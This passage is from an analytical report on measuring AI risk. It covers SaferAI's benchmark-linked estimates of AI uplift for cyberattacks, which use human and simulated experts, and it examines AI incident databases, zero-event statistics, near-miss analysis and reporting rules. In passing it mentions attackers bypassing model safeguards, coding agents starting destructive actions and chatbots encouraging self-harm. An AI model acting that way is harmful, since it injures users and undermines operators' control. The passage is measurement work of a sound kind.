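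The second 40% shows how much one uncertain estimate can change the result of such a chain. Sources put the share of ransomware attacks that involve stolen data anywhere from 30% to 96%, and they weren't all measuring the same thing. SaferAI called the evidence unclear and used the figure that was easiest to apply. If 80% of the groups both encrypt and steal data, there are about 20 groups instead of 10, and the baseline loss doubles.

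The baseline probabilities for the steps of this attack are 60% for initial access, 50% for execution, 70% for privilege escalation, 65% for lateral movement, 80% for impact and about 30% for payment. An attacker therefore gets through the first five steps in about 11% of attempts and receives a payment in about 3%. AI can improve a step that already succeeds 80% of the time by a factor of 1.25 at most. The number of groups and the damage have no such ceiling, and the experts disagreed most about these two factors.

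### Linking the estimates to test scores

SaferAI wanted its estimates to remain usable when new models came out, so it tied them to risk indicators, which are measurable quantities that a risk estimate depends on. It looked at more than 20 cyber benchmarks and kept two. Cybench consists of 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench is based on real software flaws for which companies paid rewards. SaferAI ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty. For a given task, it asked the experts how likely attackers would be to succeed at a particular step if they had full use of an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder.

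The baseline corresponds to a model that can't solve even the easiest of the chosen tasks. Most of the baseline data comes from a period when this was nearly true. In May 2024, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench tasks.

For the "state of the art", SaferAI had to convert a score into a single hardest task, and the conversion was rough. The best BountyBench result it had came from an OpenAI agent that found five of the flaws, which SaferAI ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47 in difficulty. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would take the total past 113, so SaferAI treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. The agent had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones. The experts were therefore estimating the effects of a model whose abilities follow the difficulty ranking more neatly than those of any existing model.

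Neither benchmark covers social engineering (deceiving people rather than computers) or negotiation with victims. The experts found it hard to say what a model's ability to find software flaws implies about its ability to extract a ransom. Some argued that skills used to improve together, so a model that coded well also wrote well, but that newer training methods can produce a model that excels at technical work and writes no better than before.

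Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. SaferAI fitted distributions to these ranges and drew from them many times, a technique called Monte Carlo sampling. For each draw, a program picked one expert at random, took one value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplied the values. Each draw used only one expert because an expert who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed often.

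The spread of the results shows how unsure the experts are about the average loss. It leaves out variation from year to year, so it isn't an exceedance curve. Murray and colleagues think their method probably underestimates the total when a few enormous losses dominate, and they recommend modelling those losses separately.

### Nine experts and five simulated ones

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, ransomware against small firms, which has ten factors to estimate at five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates with reasons. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters and made a second, final round of estimates.

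The discussion revealed disagreements that a single number would have hidden. Some experts thought the main barrier for new groups was earning the trust of a ransomware service, not technical skill. LockBit, once the largest service, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. AI doesn't help much with earning that trust. Others thought new groups could do without a service by using old code that anyone can download. The reply was that victims have little reason to pay a gang nobody has heard of. The experts also disagreed about whether groups would carry out more attacks if they could, since each attack adds to the risk of arrest.

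Some answers were odd. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same estimate for every level of difficulty. SaferAI also checked whether the experts furthest from the group's average gave the widest ranges, as they should if they took their colleagues' views seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts did this and others hardly did.

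The review of the baselines was more encouraging. Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three, which suggests the reviewer was not simply approving everything. But this was one person checking figures about past attacks, which is easier than predicting the effect of a model that doesn't exist yet.

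Human experts were too slow and too scarce for the other eight scenarios, so SaferAI had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and an intelligence analyst. The simulated experts supplied uplift estimates for all nine scenarios. SaferAI skipped a second round because it had made little difference in earlier trials. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

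On the shared scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of groups were often lower, by up to 70%. The humans' estimate of the total uplift was much larger, in places more than ten times as large.

A model that multiplies its inputs can easily produce a gap of that size. If the simulated experts are 6% lower on each of six probabilities, the product is about 31% lower. If they are also 70% lower on each of two other quantities, the total falls by a further factor of about 11. Close agreement on the six probabilities is therefore weak evidence of agreement on the total.

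It isn't clear which group is more accurate. SaferAI found that the simulated experts resembled the more cautious humans and suspects their totals are too low. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated a lower risk for a model that could solve a harder task, although the instructions said it could solve all the easier ones too. The humans mostly avoided this logical mistake.

The simulated experts' underestimates can change the order of the scenarios because they weren't the same factor for every scenario. The largest gaps were in the quantities, such as the number of attackers, so a scenario in which AI mainly brings in new attackers is likely to look less serious than it should, compared with one in which AI mainly makes each attack more likely to succeed.

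### Where the estimates put the uplift

The table shows how the expected loss in each scenario changes when attackers have full use of the best AI of October 2025.

| Scenario | Attacker | Expected loss compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | amateur (OC1) | higher, by the largest factor |
| Data theft with bought passwords | one to three people (OC2) | higher |
| Stealing logins to sell | one to three people (OC2) | higher |
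| Flooding a company's systems with traffic | professional group (OC3) | higher |
| Ransomware against small firms | professional group (OC3) | higher |
| Ransomware against large firms | professional group (OC3) | lower |
| Sabotage of a regional power utility | leading cyber institution (OC4) | higher |
| Sabotage of a very large power utility | leading cyber institution (OC4) | higher |
| Espionage against an arms maker | a state's top cyber unit (OC5) | lower |

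Phishing comes first because, according to the simulated experts, AI can already write personalised emails and gather information about their recipients. After that there is no clear pattern. AI doesn't consistently help amateurs more than professionals or the reverse. None of the four factors dominates, and the number of attempts per actor is never the main one. In the password scenario, AI makes attacks more numerous but no more likely to succeed, so a defender should probably prepare for more attacks rather than more skilled attackers.

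The paired scenarios gave mixed evidence on whether AI lets attackers move on to larger victims. More ransomware groups attack small firms when they have AI, but the number attacking large firms hardly changes. Attackers shift towards large power utilities as AI improves, although successful attacks increase more against small ones.

These are increases relative to each scenario's baseline, so they have the drawback that Koessler and colleagues illustrated with heart attacks and sharks. An insurer who wants to know where the extra losses will fall needs the increases in dollars, which depend much more on the uncertain baselines.

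The two falls look strange, since attackers can always choose not to use AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives two reasons. First, the simulated experts argued in their written rationales that the AI of the time would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. The second reason is statistical, as the simulated experts often gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had.

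Narrowing the range can change an estimate a lot. For quantities, SaferAI uses a distribution whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where m is the best guess and a and b are the lowest and highest possible values. Suppose the baseline for the number of groups has a best guess of 10 and bounds of 0 and 60. The mean is 16.7, above the best guess because of the long upper tail. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess at 10 but gives bounds of 5 and 18, the mean falls to 10.5. The number of groups appears to drop by 37%, although nobody predicted a drop. If the means for attempts and damage fall by the same percentage, the expected loss falls by three quarters.

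So the falls are poor evidence that AI makes states worse at espionage. In November 2025, a month after the scores in the model, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that relied heavily on AI. The same effect could be hiding some of the uplift in the other seven scenarios. Having estimators adjust the baseline range instead of drawing a new one would be an easy way to prevent it.

The scores are also out of date. The Cybench level is based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of the 37 tasks Anthropic ran. The BountyBench level is based on an older model because nobody had updated the public results, and SaferAI thought this probably made its estimates too low even at the time. Developers have since released stronger models, so the comparisons in the table describe the autumn of 2025.

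The estimates are tied to tasks rather than particular models, so they can be updated without asking the experts again. Someone with a new model's results can look up the hardest task it solves and read off the corresponding risk. For most scenarios, this moves the estimate towards the paper's other setting, in which a model solves essentially every task in both benchmarks and expected losses are significantly higher. In the scenario of sabotage against a very large utility, for example, the simulated experts thought that the AI of 2025 couldn't help much with sophisticated exploits but that a model this capable probably could. A better BountyBench score should matter more than a better Cybench score, because the human experts' estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench performance.

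The method stops working once models solve every benchmark task, because they all get the same risk estimate even if one is far more capable. SaferAI would then need harder benchmarks and a new round of expert estimates.

SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but considers them useful for comparing and prioritising risks. Using them to compare steps or factors within one scenario seems reasonable. Comparisons between scenarios are less reliable, because the ranking depends on simulated experts, which SaferAI has checked against humans in only one of the nine scenarios.

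The models are also of little help in deciding which deployment settings to guard. They specify the user and the target, but assume that the attacker has bypassed all safeguards and leave out defenders' responses. SaferAI suggests adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gains full access to the model. In the invented example above, if only 30% of attackers gained full access, the uplift would fall from $78.6 million to roughly $24 million. The $60 million baseline would stay the same, since those attacks don't need AI. If someone could estimate this probability, a developer could use it to compare a product that has strict safeguards with one that has weak safeguards.

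### Estimating costs, or only orders of magnitude

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez et al., 2025) examines the resources each step of an attack takes rather than how often the step succeeds. According to Murray and colleagues, the study drew on more than 12,000 real incidents in which attackers used AI or tried to. Experts identified the bottlenecks, the steps that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources, and the researchers then measured how much AI reduces the resources needed for each.

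This approach has some advantages. It starts from a record of what attackers have tried to do with AI, and "this step now costs half as much" is easier to understand than a change in a conditional probability. Costs also influence how many people attempt an attack. But the analyst has to convert time, money and expertise into a common unit, and the result doesn't include the harm to the victim.

Analysts can identify different bottlenecks depending on whether they look at costs or probabilities. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, including $40,000 for one step and $3,000 for another. The $3,000 step fails 80% of the time, and the others always succeed, so each successful attack costs an average of $500,000. If AI halves the cost of the $40,000 step, that average falls to $400,000. If AI instead doubles the success rate of the $3,000 step, the average falls to $250,000. An analyst using the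 10% rule would overlook the cheaper step, while one who considered only probabilities would miss the saving on the more expensive one. Murray and colleagues regard the approaches as complementary, which seems right.

Another, less precise alternative is to place each scenario in bands for likelihood and severity that span orders of magnitude, as Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) do in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They suggest estimating likelihood by multiplying the probability that a capability exists, the probability that somebody misuses it if it exists, and the probability that the misuse leads to harm. For example, invented values of 90%, 10% and 5% give 0.45%, which would fall in a band from 0.1% to 1%.

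Bands suit the quality of the evidence, since there is little point in reporting two significant figures if human and simulated experts differ by a factor of ten. The method also starts with what the model can do and works forward to possible harms, so it can consider scenarios that have never happened. It could therefore include the novel attacks that SaferAI's first rule excludes, although Murray and colleagues warn that the number of scenarios may become overwhelming.

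However, bands can't separate risks of similar size. For example, the expected losses from the chat service, the coding agents and the plant control system would all fall in the same band. Safeguards that cut a probability from 0.8% to 0.2% wouldn't change a scenario's band, even though they prevent three quarters of the harm. An analyst could reasonably use bands to sort a long list of scenarios and then build detailed models for the few in the highest bands.

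### Asking experts for the total

Some critics doubt that decomposition is worth the effort. An analyst could instead describe a new AI model to the same experts, including everything known about it besides its benchmark scores, and ask how much damage it will cause in a year. The epidemic forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute's panels were estimates of this kind.

Asking experts directly lets them consider factors that the equation leaves out. When an attack becomes more profitable, more criminals attempt it. As losses mount, companies spend more on defence, governments may step in, and the easiest victims eventually run out. SaferAI's models include none of these effects. Murray and colleagues acknowledge, for instance, that they ignore the link between the probability of success and the number of attackers.

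The link between the number of attempts and their success rate can change the total noticeably. Suppose experts think AI will result in either 1,000 attempts with a 10% success rate or 3,000 attempts with a 30% success rate, and consider both equally likely. The expected number of successes is 500. An analyst who treats attempts and success rates as independent would multiply the averages, 2,000 and 20%, and get 400. Better defences would lower the estimate, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

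Breaking a scenario into steps may also hide disagreement among experts. Experts who agree on every step but would give very different totals must disagree about how the steps combine, and the modeller decides that for them by choosing the equation.

Murray and colleagues concede that an expert who estimates a whole stage of an attack can draw on implicit knowledge of many routes, some of which a detailed model will inevitably leave out. But they argue that a broad question forces people to weigh many factors at once, which reduces accuracy. A narrow question is more self-contained and can be matched to a benchmark that measures the relevant skill. Publishing separate numbers also lets critics point to the exact one they think is wrong. If two experts give only totals, such as $50 million and $500 million, nobody can tell whether they disagree about the number of criminals or the size of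 ransoms, or were imagining different attacks.

Which approach is better depends on the question. For estimating the total risk, the critics seem to have the stronger case, since an omitted factor could easily matter more than better estimates of the steps. But a single total doesn't show where the risk comes from, which a defender needs to know when choosing between protecting backups and training staff to recognise phishing. With enough experts, an analyst could use both approaches. If the direct estimate were five times higher than the product of the parts, the gap would be a reason to look for something missing from the model.

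Neither approach has had a proper test. Murray and colleagues propose registering predictions before experiments that compare attackers with and without AI, and checking the models against data from security companies. One of their ransomware models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, attacks per group will rise enough for those companies to notice. If the companies saw no rise, the estimate of attempts per group would probably be wrong. A rise would be harder to interpret, because criminals and defenders also change their methods for other reasons, and new AI models come out in the meantime.

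## What few and unevenly reported incidents can show

Several organisations now collect AI incidents, and their records contain thousands of entries. Most entries come from news stories, and hardly any include a figure for how much people used the system. The records contain no cases of the largest harms, such as an AI-assisted epidemic. Incident counts are therefore a less firm basis for an estimate than they seem when compared with expert opinion. An analyst can correct for some of these problems, but the estimate often depends more on the corrections than on the counts.

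### The main records

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to include an event only if it probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Errors confined to testing and software flaws that nobody has exploited don't usually count. The test is looser than a measurement of uplift, since a fraud committed with a cloned voice still gets an entry even if the fraudster could have taken the same money with a forged letter.

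Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or one they have already recorded. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named people. Most of these contributors submit articles they happen to read, so the totals depend partly on what a small group reads.

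The AI Incident Database held over 750 incidents when its editors wrote *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) and 1,460 in spring 2026. Atherton (2026) counted 108 new entries in the *AI Incident Roundup* for November 2025 to January 2026 and 148 in the roundup for May to July 2026. By mid-November, the numbering on the database's home page had reached 1828. The consultancy RockCyber quotes yearly totals from Stanford's AI Index of 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that such totals can change because the database keeps updating its figures for past years.

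The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a larger and more automated monitor. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. An incident is an event that led, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these.

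The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in spring 2026. It listed about 17,629 entries of both kinds in mid-September and about 18,935 some eight weeks later, or roughly 23 new entries a day. Many of the hazards are warnings rather than events in which something nearly went wrong. The September entries include a speech by China's minister of state security about foreign spies using AI, and two hazards, both dated 12 September, for the same news that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to slow AI development.

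MIT's incident tracker takes all its reports from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify them by cause, type of risk, severity and other features, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) lists the three most common types of risk as discrimination and toxicity, malicious actors, and failures or limitations of AI systems. The repository's *AI Incident Tracker* page lists deepfake video generation as the most common purpose of the systems involved.

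The tracker's severity ratings aren't precise enough for an analyst to fit the tail of a distribution and build an exceedance curve. When two expert reviewers independently rated the same ten incidents, their agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Some language models agreed with the reviewers' final consensus better than the reviewers had agreed with each other, which is reassuring about the models but doesn't make the ratings precise enough for this use.

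Developers can see misuse that never reaches the news because they monitor their own models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish reports on cases they have found, and each company decides what to include. The reports usually count malicious users or campaigns rather than harms. For example, Mengesha and colleagues cite data that Anthropic shared with Verizon for a report on data breaches, covering 793 actors who broke Anthropic's rules between March 2025 and February 2026. The median actor sought help with about 15 attack techniques. A confirmed violation may not have led to a successful attack, so the count is a poor guide to the number of victims. A higher count in the next report could reflect more attackers or better detection.

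### Why the counts mislead

Mengesha and colleagues separate three factors that a raw count mixes together:

reports = amount of use × harms per unit of use × share of harms reported

The last factor can vary widely. Before a harm enters a database, somebody has to detect it, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and pass it on to someone who will report it. The report has to reach the database, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If 80% of the harms that reach each of these six stages get through it, the database contains 26% of all harms. If half get through each stage, it contains 1.6%.

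Dramatic events that affect English speakers, such as a shocking reply from an American chatbot that spreads on social media, tend to be reported. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. Its victims may never find out why they can't get a loan, and no journalist writes about it.

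Suppose X is a public chatbot service and Y is a fleet of agents that companies use internally. X has six reported incidents per 1,000 deployment-years (a deployment-year is one deployment running for one year) and Y has two, so X looks three times as risky. But if people report 60% of the incidents in X and only 10% of those in Y, the true figures are 10 and 20, and Y is twice as risky as X. The analyst can rank the two settings without knowing the exact shares, because Y is riskier whenever the share of incidents reported in Y is less than a third of the share reported in X.

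Trends are somewhat safer than levels, because reporting bias cancels out when one year's count is divided by another's, provided the bias stays constant. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that AI-related incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. If the share of harms that were reported rose from 10% to 15%, the count would rise by 50% even if the number of harms stayed the same.

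The OECD points out that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this share doesn't measure safety. More articles about AI companies' finances would lower it without making any system safer. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, has a similar problem. It sorts entries from the OECD's incident monitor into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. Because the shares add up to 100%, an increase in deepfake stories can make privacy violations appear to decline.

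Duplicates, by contrast, inflate the counts. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later articles are likely to become separate entries. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm, or failing to discourage it, they found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

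A single entry can also cover thousands of victims. One entry in the AI Incident Database describes a Taiwanese romance scam in which a group allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least $28 million. An analyst who counts entries gives this scam the same weight as an entry about one bus hitting a stone wall.

### Supplying the denominators

The editors of the AI Incident Database cite aviation, where deaths per passenger-mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, as a model. Few such rates exist for AI, but Mengesha and colleagues constructed denominators for two cases in the United States.

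| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes of self-driving vehicles | 537 | 1,021 |
| Miles driven | 57 million | 187 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 |
| Chatbot conversations in which users seek support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Those in which the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share of these conversations that go wrong | 60% | 33% |

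In both cases the harm increased but the rate fell. The crash figures are the stronger evidence, because companies have to report crashes to the American road safety regulator. The mileage is less certain, because Mengesha and colleagues estimated it for 2025 by scaling up the distance driven by Waymo, the largest operator, using two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles with the lower share and about 7.5 with the higher one, both below the 2024 rate.

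Comparing companies would be difficult. Waymo accounts for 49% of the miles and 68% of the crash reports. Taken at face value, these figures give Waymo over twice as many reported crashes per mile as its competitors. The difference might arise because Waymo is less safe, drives on busier streets or reports minor damage more carefully.

The chatbot figures depend on much bolder assumptions. OpenAI has said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and it has published how often its models respond badly. Mengesha and colleagues applied these numbers to all chatbots and both years. OpenAI measured the responses on especially challenging conversations, so the estimated number of bad replies is probably too high. The decline in the rate is more believable than its level, but after allowing for errors in the inputs, Mengesha and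 colleagues put the probability that the rate fell while use rose at only 59%, compared with 91% for self-driving vehicles.

They call this combination "mitigating". If use and the rate of harm both rise, the risk is "escalating", and if both fall, it is "receding". The risk is "concentrating" only when fewer people are exposed but the rate of harm rises. This label describes change over time, so a setting can be "concentrating" and still account for a tiny part of the total risk.

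The method works much less well for misuse. Attackers don't disclose how many attacks they attempt, and victims rarely report the ones that fail. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms lead to data breaches. Verizon's reports showed breaches at these firms falling from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the sector's breaches were at firms of unknown size, so breaches at large firms may not have fallen at all. No source recorded which attacks used AI, and nobody knew the total number of attacks. The researchers concluded that the trend was unclassifiable.

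Nobody seems to have directly measured what share of AI incidents goes unreported. As a rough comparison, the AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025, while the chatbots gave an estimated 4 million bad replies. Most of those replies probably didn't lead to an injury that anyone could report, so the gap doesn't mean the database misses nearly all serious cases.

Epidemiologists estimate the number of missing cases by comparing two lists, a method called capture-recapture. If one list has 40 incidents, another has 30 and 20 appear on both, the second list includes half of the incidents on the first. If it also includes half of all incidents, its 30 are half of a total of 60, ten of which appear on neither list. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both rely mainly on the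 news, so an incident on one is much more likely to be on the other, and the estimate would be too low. Comparing a news database with insurance claims or hospital records would be more informative.

### When the record shows no incidents

Atherton and McGregor warn that a lack of entries does not show that a sector or country has no incidents. Even with perfect reporting, a setting with no incidents in 1,000 deployment-years could still have some risk. If the chance of an incident is p per deployment-year, the probability of seeing none in that time is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, which is therefore the 95% upper limit. Higher rates are possible, but the chance of seeing no incidents would then be below 5%.

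The upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of deployment-years. Under-reporting raises it in proportion. If people report only one incident in ten, 1,000 deployment-years without a report provide about as much evidence as 100 with perfect reporting, and the limit is 3%. A thousand copies of one model also provide less evidence than a thousand independent systems would, because the copies could all have the same undiscovered fault.

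A clean record proves very little about a single system. If the plant control system, setting C, has run for four years without an accident, the 95% upper limit on its yearly risk is 53%. A range from zero to 53% is of little use to an insurer, so analysts often want a single estimate. That requires a prior, which is a view of how likely each possible rate was before the data came in.

Laplace's rule of succession treats every possible probability as equally likely in advance. After n trials with k events, it gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) for the next trial. With no events in four years, the chance of one next year is 1/6, or 17%.

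The analyst could just as well count 48 months. The rule then gives a 49/50 chance that the next month is clean, 50/51 for the month after that, and so on. The product of the first 12 of these chances is 49/61, so the chance of at least one event in 12 months is 20%. The estimate changes even though the plant hasn't, because treating all monthly probabilities as equally likely is a different assumption from treating all yearly ones that way.

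One can avoid choosing a period by modelling the rate of events directly. If the prior is proportional to λ^(a − 1), where λ is the yearly rate, the chance of at least one event in the year after T clean years is

1 − (T/(T + 1))^a

A flat prior has a = 1 and gives 20% after four years. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that gives more weight to low rates, has a = ½ and gives 11%. Waiting longer lowers both figures, but one remains about twice the other. After 40 years without an event, they are 2.4% and 1.2%. The estimates converge only when events occur. With ten events in 40 years, the flat prior gives an average of 0.275 events a year and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.263.

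So when an analyst reports a risk of 11% or 20% after four years without an incident, that figure comes mostly from the prior. Analysts would do better to base the prior on evidence, most obviously the record of similar settings.

### Borrowing evidence from similar settings

Suppose an analyst has studied a group of similar deployments and summarises what they show about a new one as a gamma distribution worth two events in 200 deployment-years. The gamma distribution is convenient here because updating it only requires addition. If the new setting has k events in n deployment-years, the estimated rate is

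(2 + k)/(200 + n)

With three events in 100 deployment-years, the setting's observed rate is 3%, but the formula gives 5/300, or 1.7%. With no events in 100 deployment-years, it gives 0.7% instead of zero. Both estimates move towards the group's average of 1%, because luck probably explains part of an unusually bad record or a perfect one. The prior matters less as the setting's own record grows, so the same 3% rate over 1,000 deployment-years, or 30 events, would give 2.7%.

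The analyst can estimate the weight of the prior from how much observed rates vary between settings. For example, if many settings each have 100 deployment-years of data and their observed rates average 1%, chance alone would give those rates a standard deviation of 1%, even if every setting had the same true rate. If the actual standard deviation is 1.22%, the total variance is about 0.00015. Chance accounts for 0.0001 of this, leaving 0.00005 for real differences between settings. Dividing the average rate of 0.01 by 0.00005 gives a prior worth 200 deployment-years of data, with two events in that time.

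If the observed rates varied more, the prior would carry less weight. With a standard deviation of 3%, real differences between settings would account for 0.0008 of the variance, and the prior would count as only 12.5 deployment-years of data. The estimated rate for the setting with three events in 100 deployment-years would then be 2.8%, close to its observed rate of 3%.

Pooling gives misleading estimates when settings differ in kind. Suppose that in two thirds of settings the model can only answer questions, and the true rate is 0.2%. In the rest, it can change live records, and the rate is 2.6%. The average is 1%, but no setting has a rate near 1%. A company gives a new agent write access and sees no incidents in 20 deployment-years. If the analyst fits one prior to all the settings, the new agent's estimated rate is about 0.8%, less than a third of the true 2.6%. The clean record is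 weak evidence of a low rate, because an agent with a 2.6% rate has a 59% chance of having no incidents in 20 deployment-years.

The remedy is to group settings by whatever changes how harm happens, especially permissions, and to pool incidents only within each group. But narrower groups contain fewer incidents, and an analyst who gives every combination of model, tools and user its own group is again estimating rates from zero events.

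The formula treats each setting's rate as a separate draw from a common distribution, but misuse rates depend on one another because attackers compare targets. A bank may have had no AI-assisted frauds because its neighbour is easier to defraud, and the first bank's rate may rise when the neighbour improves its defences. Pooling also gives an estimate that looks precise but is far too low if most incidents are hidden in every setting in the group.

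### Learning from near misses

Core damage is so rare that nuclear engineers face an extreme form of the problem of zero events. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which draws on less serious events. Plant operators must report certain faults and shutdowns, and the commission's analysts use a model of the plant to calculate the probability that each event would have led to core damage, given which safety systems were still working. They call an event a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if at least one in 1,000.

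Adding these probabilities gives a rough estimate of how often accidents should occur. Suppose 100 reactor-years produce one event that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an accident and five that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance. The sum is 0.0015 expected accidents in 100 reactor-years, or 1.5 per 100,000. This estimate draws on six events even though no accident occurred. Comparing the probabilities also shows which faults bring plants closest to an accident.

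The owner of setting C could do the same. If the control system has ten serious faults a year and each has a 0.2% chance of leading to a major accident, the yearly risk is about 2%. But the 0.2% has to come from a model of the plant. If that model omits a path to an accident, nobody will discover the omission from the near misses unless they notice one that doesn't fit the model.

Near misses can also help with more frequent incidents, although counting them isn't enough. In setting B, coding agents begin 500 destructive actions a year, and 20 of these get past the reviews and backups. If the manager uses the same records to estimate that 4% get through, multiplying 500 by 4% only gives back the original 20. Measuring the 4% separately, for example by staging 5,000 destructive actions in a copy of the system, adds new information. The manager could then combine that percentage with a month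 of real attempts, about 42 of them, to estimate the incident rate as precisely as they could from years of incidents alone. They could also explain a rise in incidents more easily, because they could check whether the agents were beginning more destructive actions or the safeguards were stopping a smaller share of them.

Current AI databases collect little of this. The AI Incident Database accepts near harms only if something external prevented the damage. A worker cutting the power to a dangerous robot qualifies, but a robot detecting the problem and shutting itself down usually doesn't. This is a reasonable rule for an archive of harms, but precursor analysts also need the events where a system's own safeguards worked, since these show how often it depends on its last one. The OECD's hazards are even less suitable, because many of them are warnings about the future.

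A comparable scheme for AI would need operators to log each time an agent exceeded its permissions or a safeguard stopped it, along with the number of tasks the agents performed. Analysts would also need to know which safeguards remained and how often each fails. For misuse, they could start from the step-by-step attack models that Murray and colleagues built, but they would need similar models for failures. This is harder for AI than for a reactor because models and permissions change, while a reactor's design stays much the same for decades.

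The scheme would also have to protect companies that report honestly. A developer that discloses 500 near misses looks worse than one that discloses none, even if the second didn't look for any. Confidential reporting to a body that publishes combined figures would reduce this problem, but outsiders would find it harder to check the figures.

### What companies have to report

The crash figures for self-driving vehicles in the United States are much better than the other figures because companies that operate these vehicles have had to report certain crashes since 2021. They must report a crash if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash caused a specified type of damage or injury. Companies still file duplicate and incomplete reports, but the figures don't depend on which crashes journalists chose to cover.

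The rules for other AI systems are narrower or less useful to outsiders. Under the EU's AI Act, providers and deployers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, and developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must report them to the EU's AI Office. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so providers and deployers of those systems may report few incidents before then. Mengesha and colleagues note that the Act does not require anyone to combine or publish the reports, and that its definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms most people would consider serious.

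California's frontier AI law applies to only a handful of developers. It requires them to report catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, but the reports don't have to be public. New York's RAISE Act will introduce similar duties in 2027. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents or encouraged companies to submit them voluntarily.

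These laws should give regulators earlier warning of severe events. They will be less useful for comparing settings, because a list of catastrophic incidents will have very few entries and won't include the total amount of use. A regulator could fix part of this with little effort by asking for the number of agent tasks or hours of use with each report, and by requiring the same figure from companies that had no incidents. Without figures from those companies, the regulator would not know the total use from which the incidents came.

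Insurers may collect better data for their own reasons. Econofact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) compares AI with early cyber insurance, where companies also lacked reliable loss data and coverage became easier to obtain as incidents accumulated. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report published by GovAI, proposes that insurers collect incident data across the industry, partly on the model of the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists studied malpractice claims to find out what was injuring patients. Claims data records the dollar loss from each incident, and insurers know how many policies they have sold, so analysts could estimate both how severe incidents are and how often they occur per policy. The data would leave out harms that nobody insures or whose victims never make a claim.

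## Exposure maps and dependence on shared models

Claims data covers only losses that have already happened. An insurer covering homes and businesses on a hurricane-prone coast can't wait for a dozen major storms before setting premiums, so it relies on a catastrophe model like those Verisk sells. The model needs an exposure map, a record of what a storm could damage and where those things are. The equivalent for AI would be a record of which firms use which models, and what they use them for.

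### From hurricanes to faulty updates

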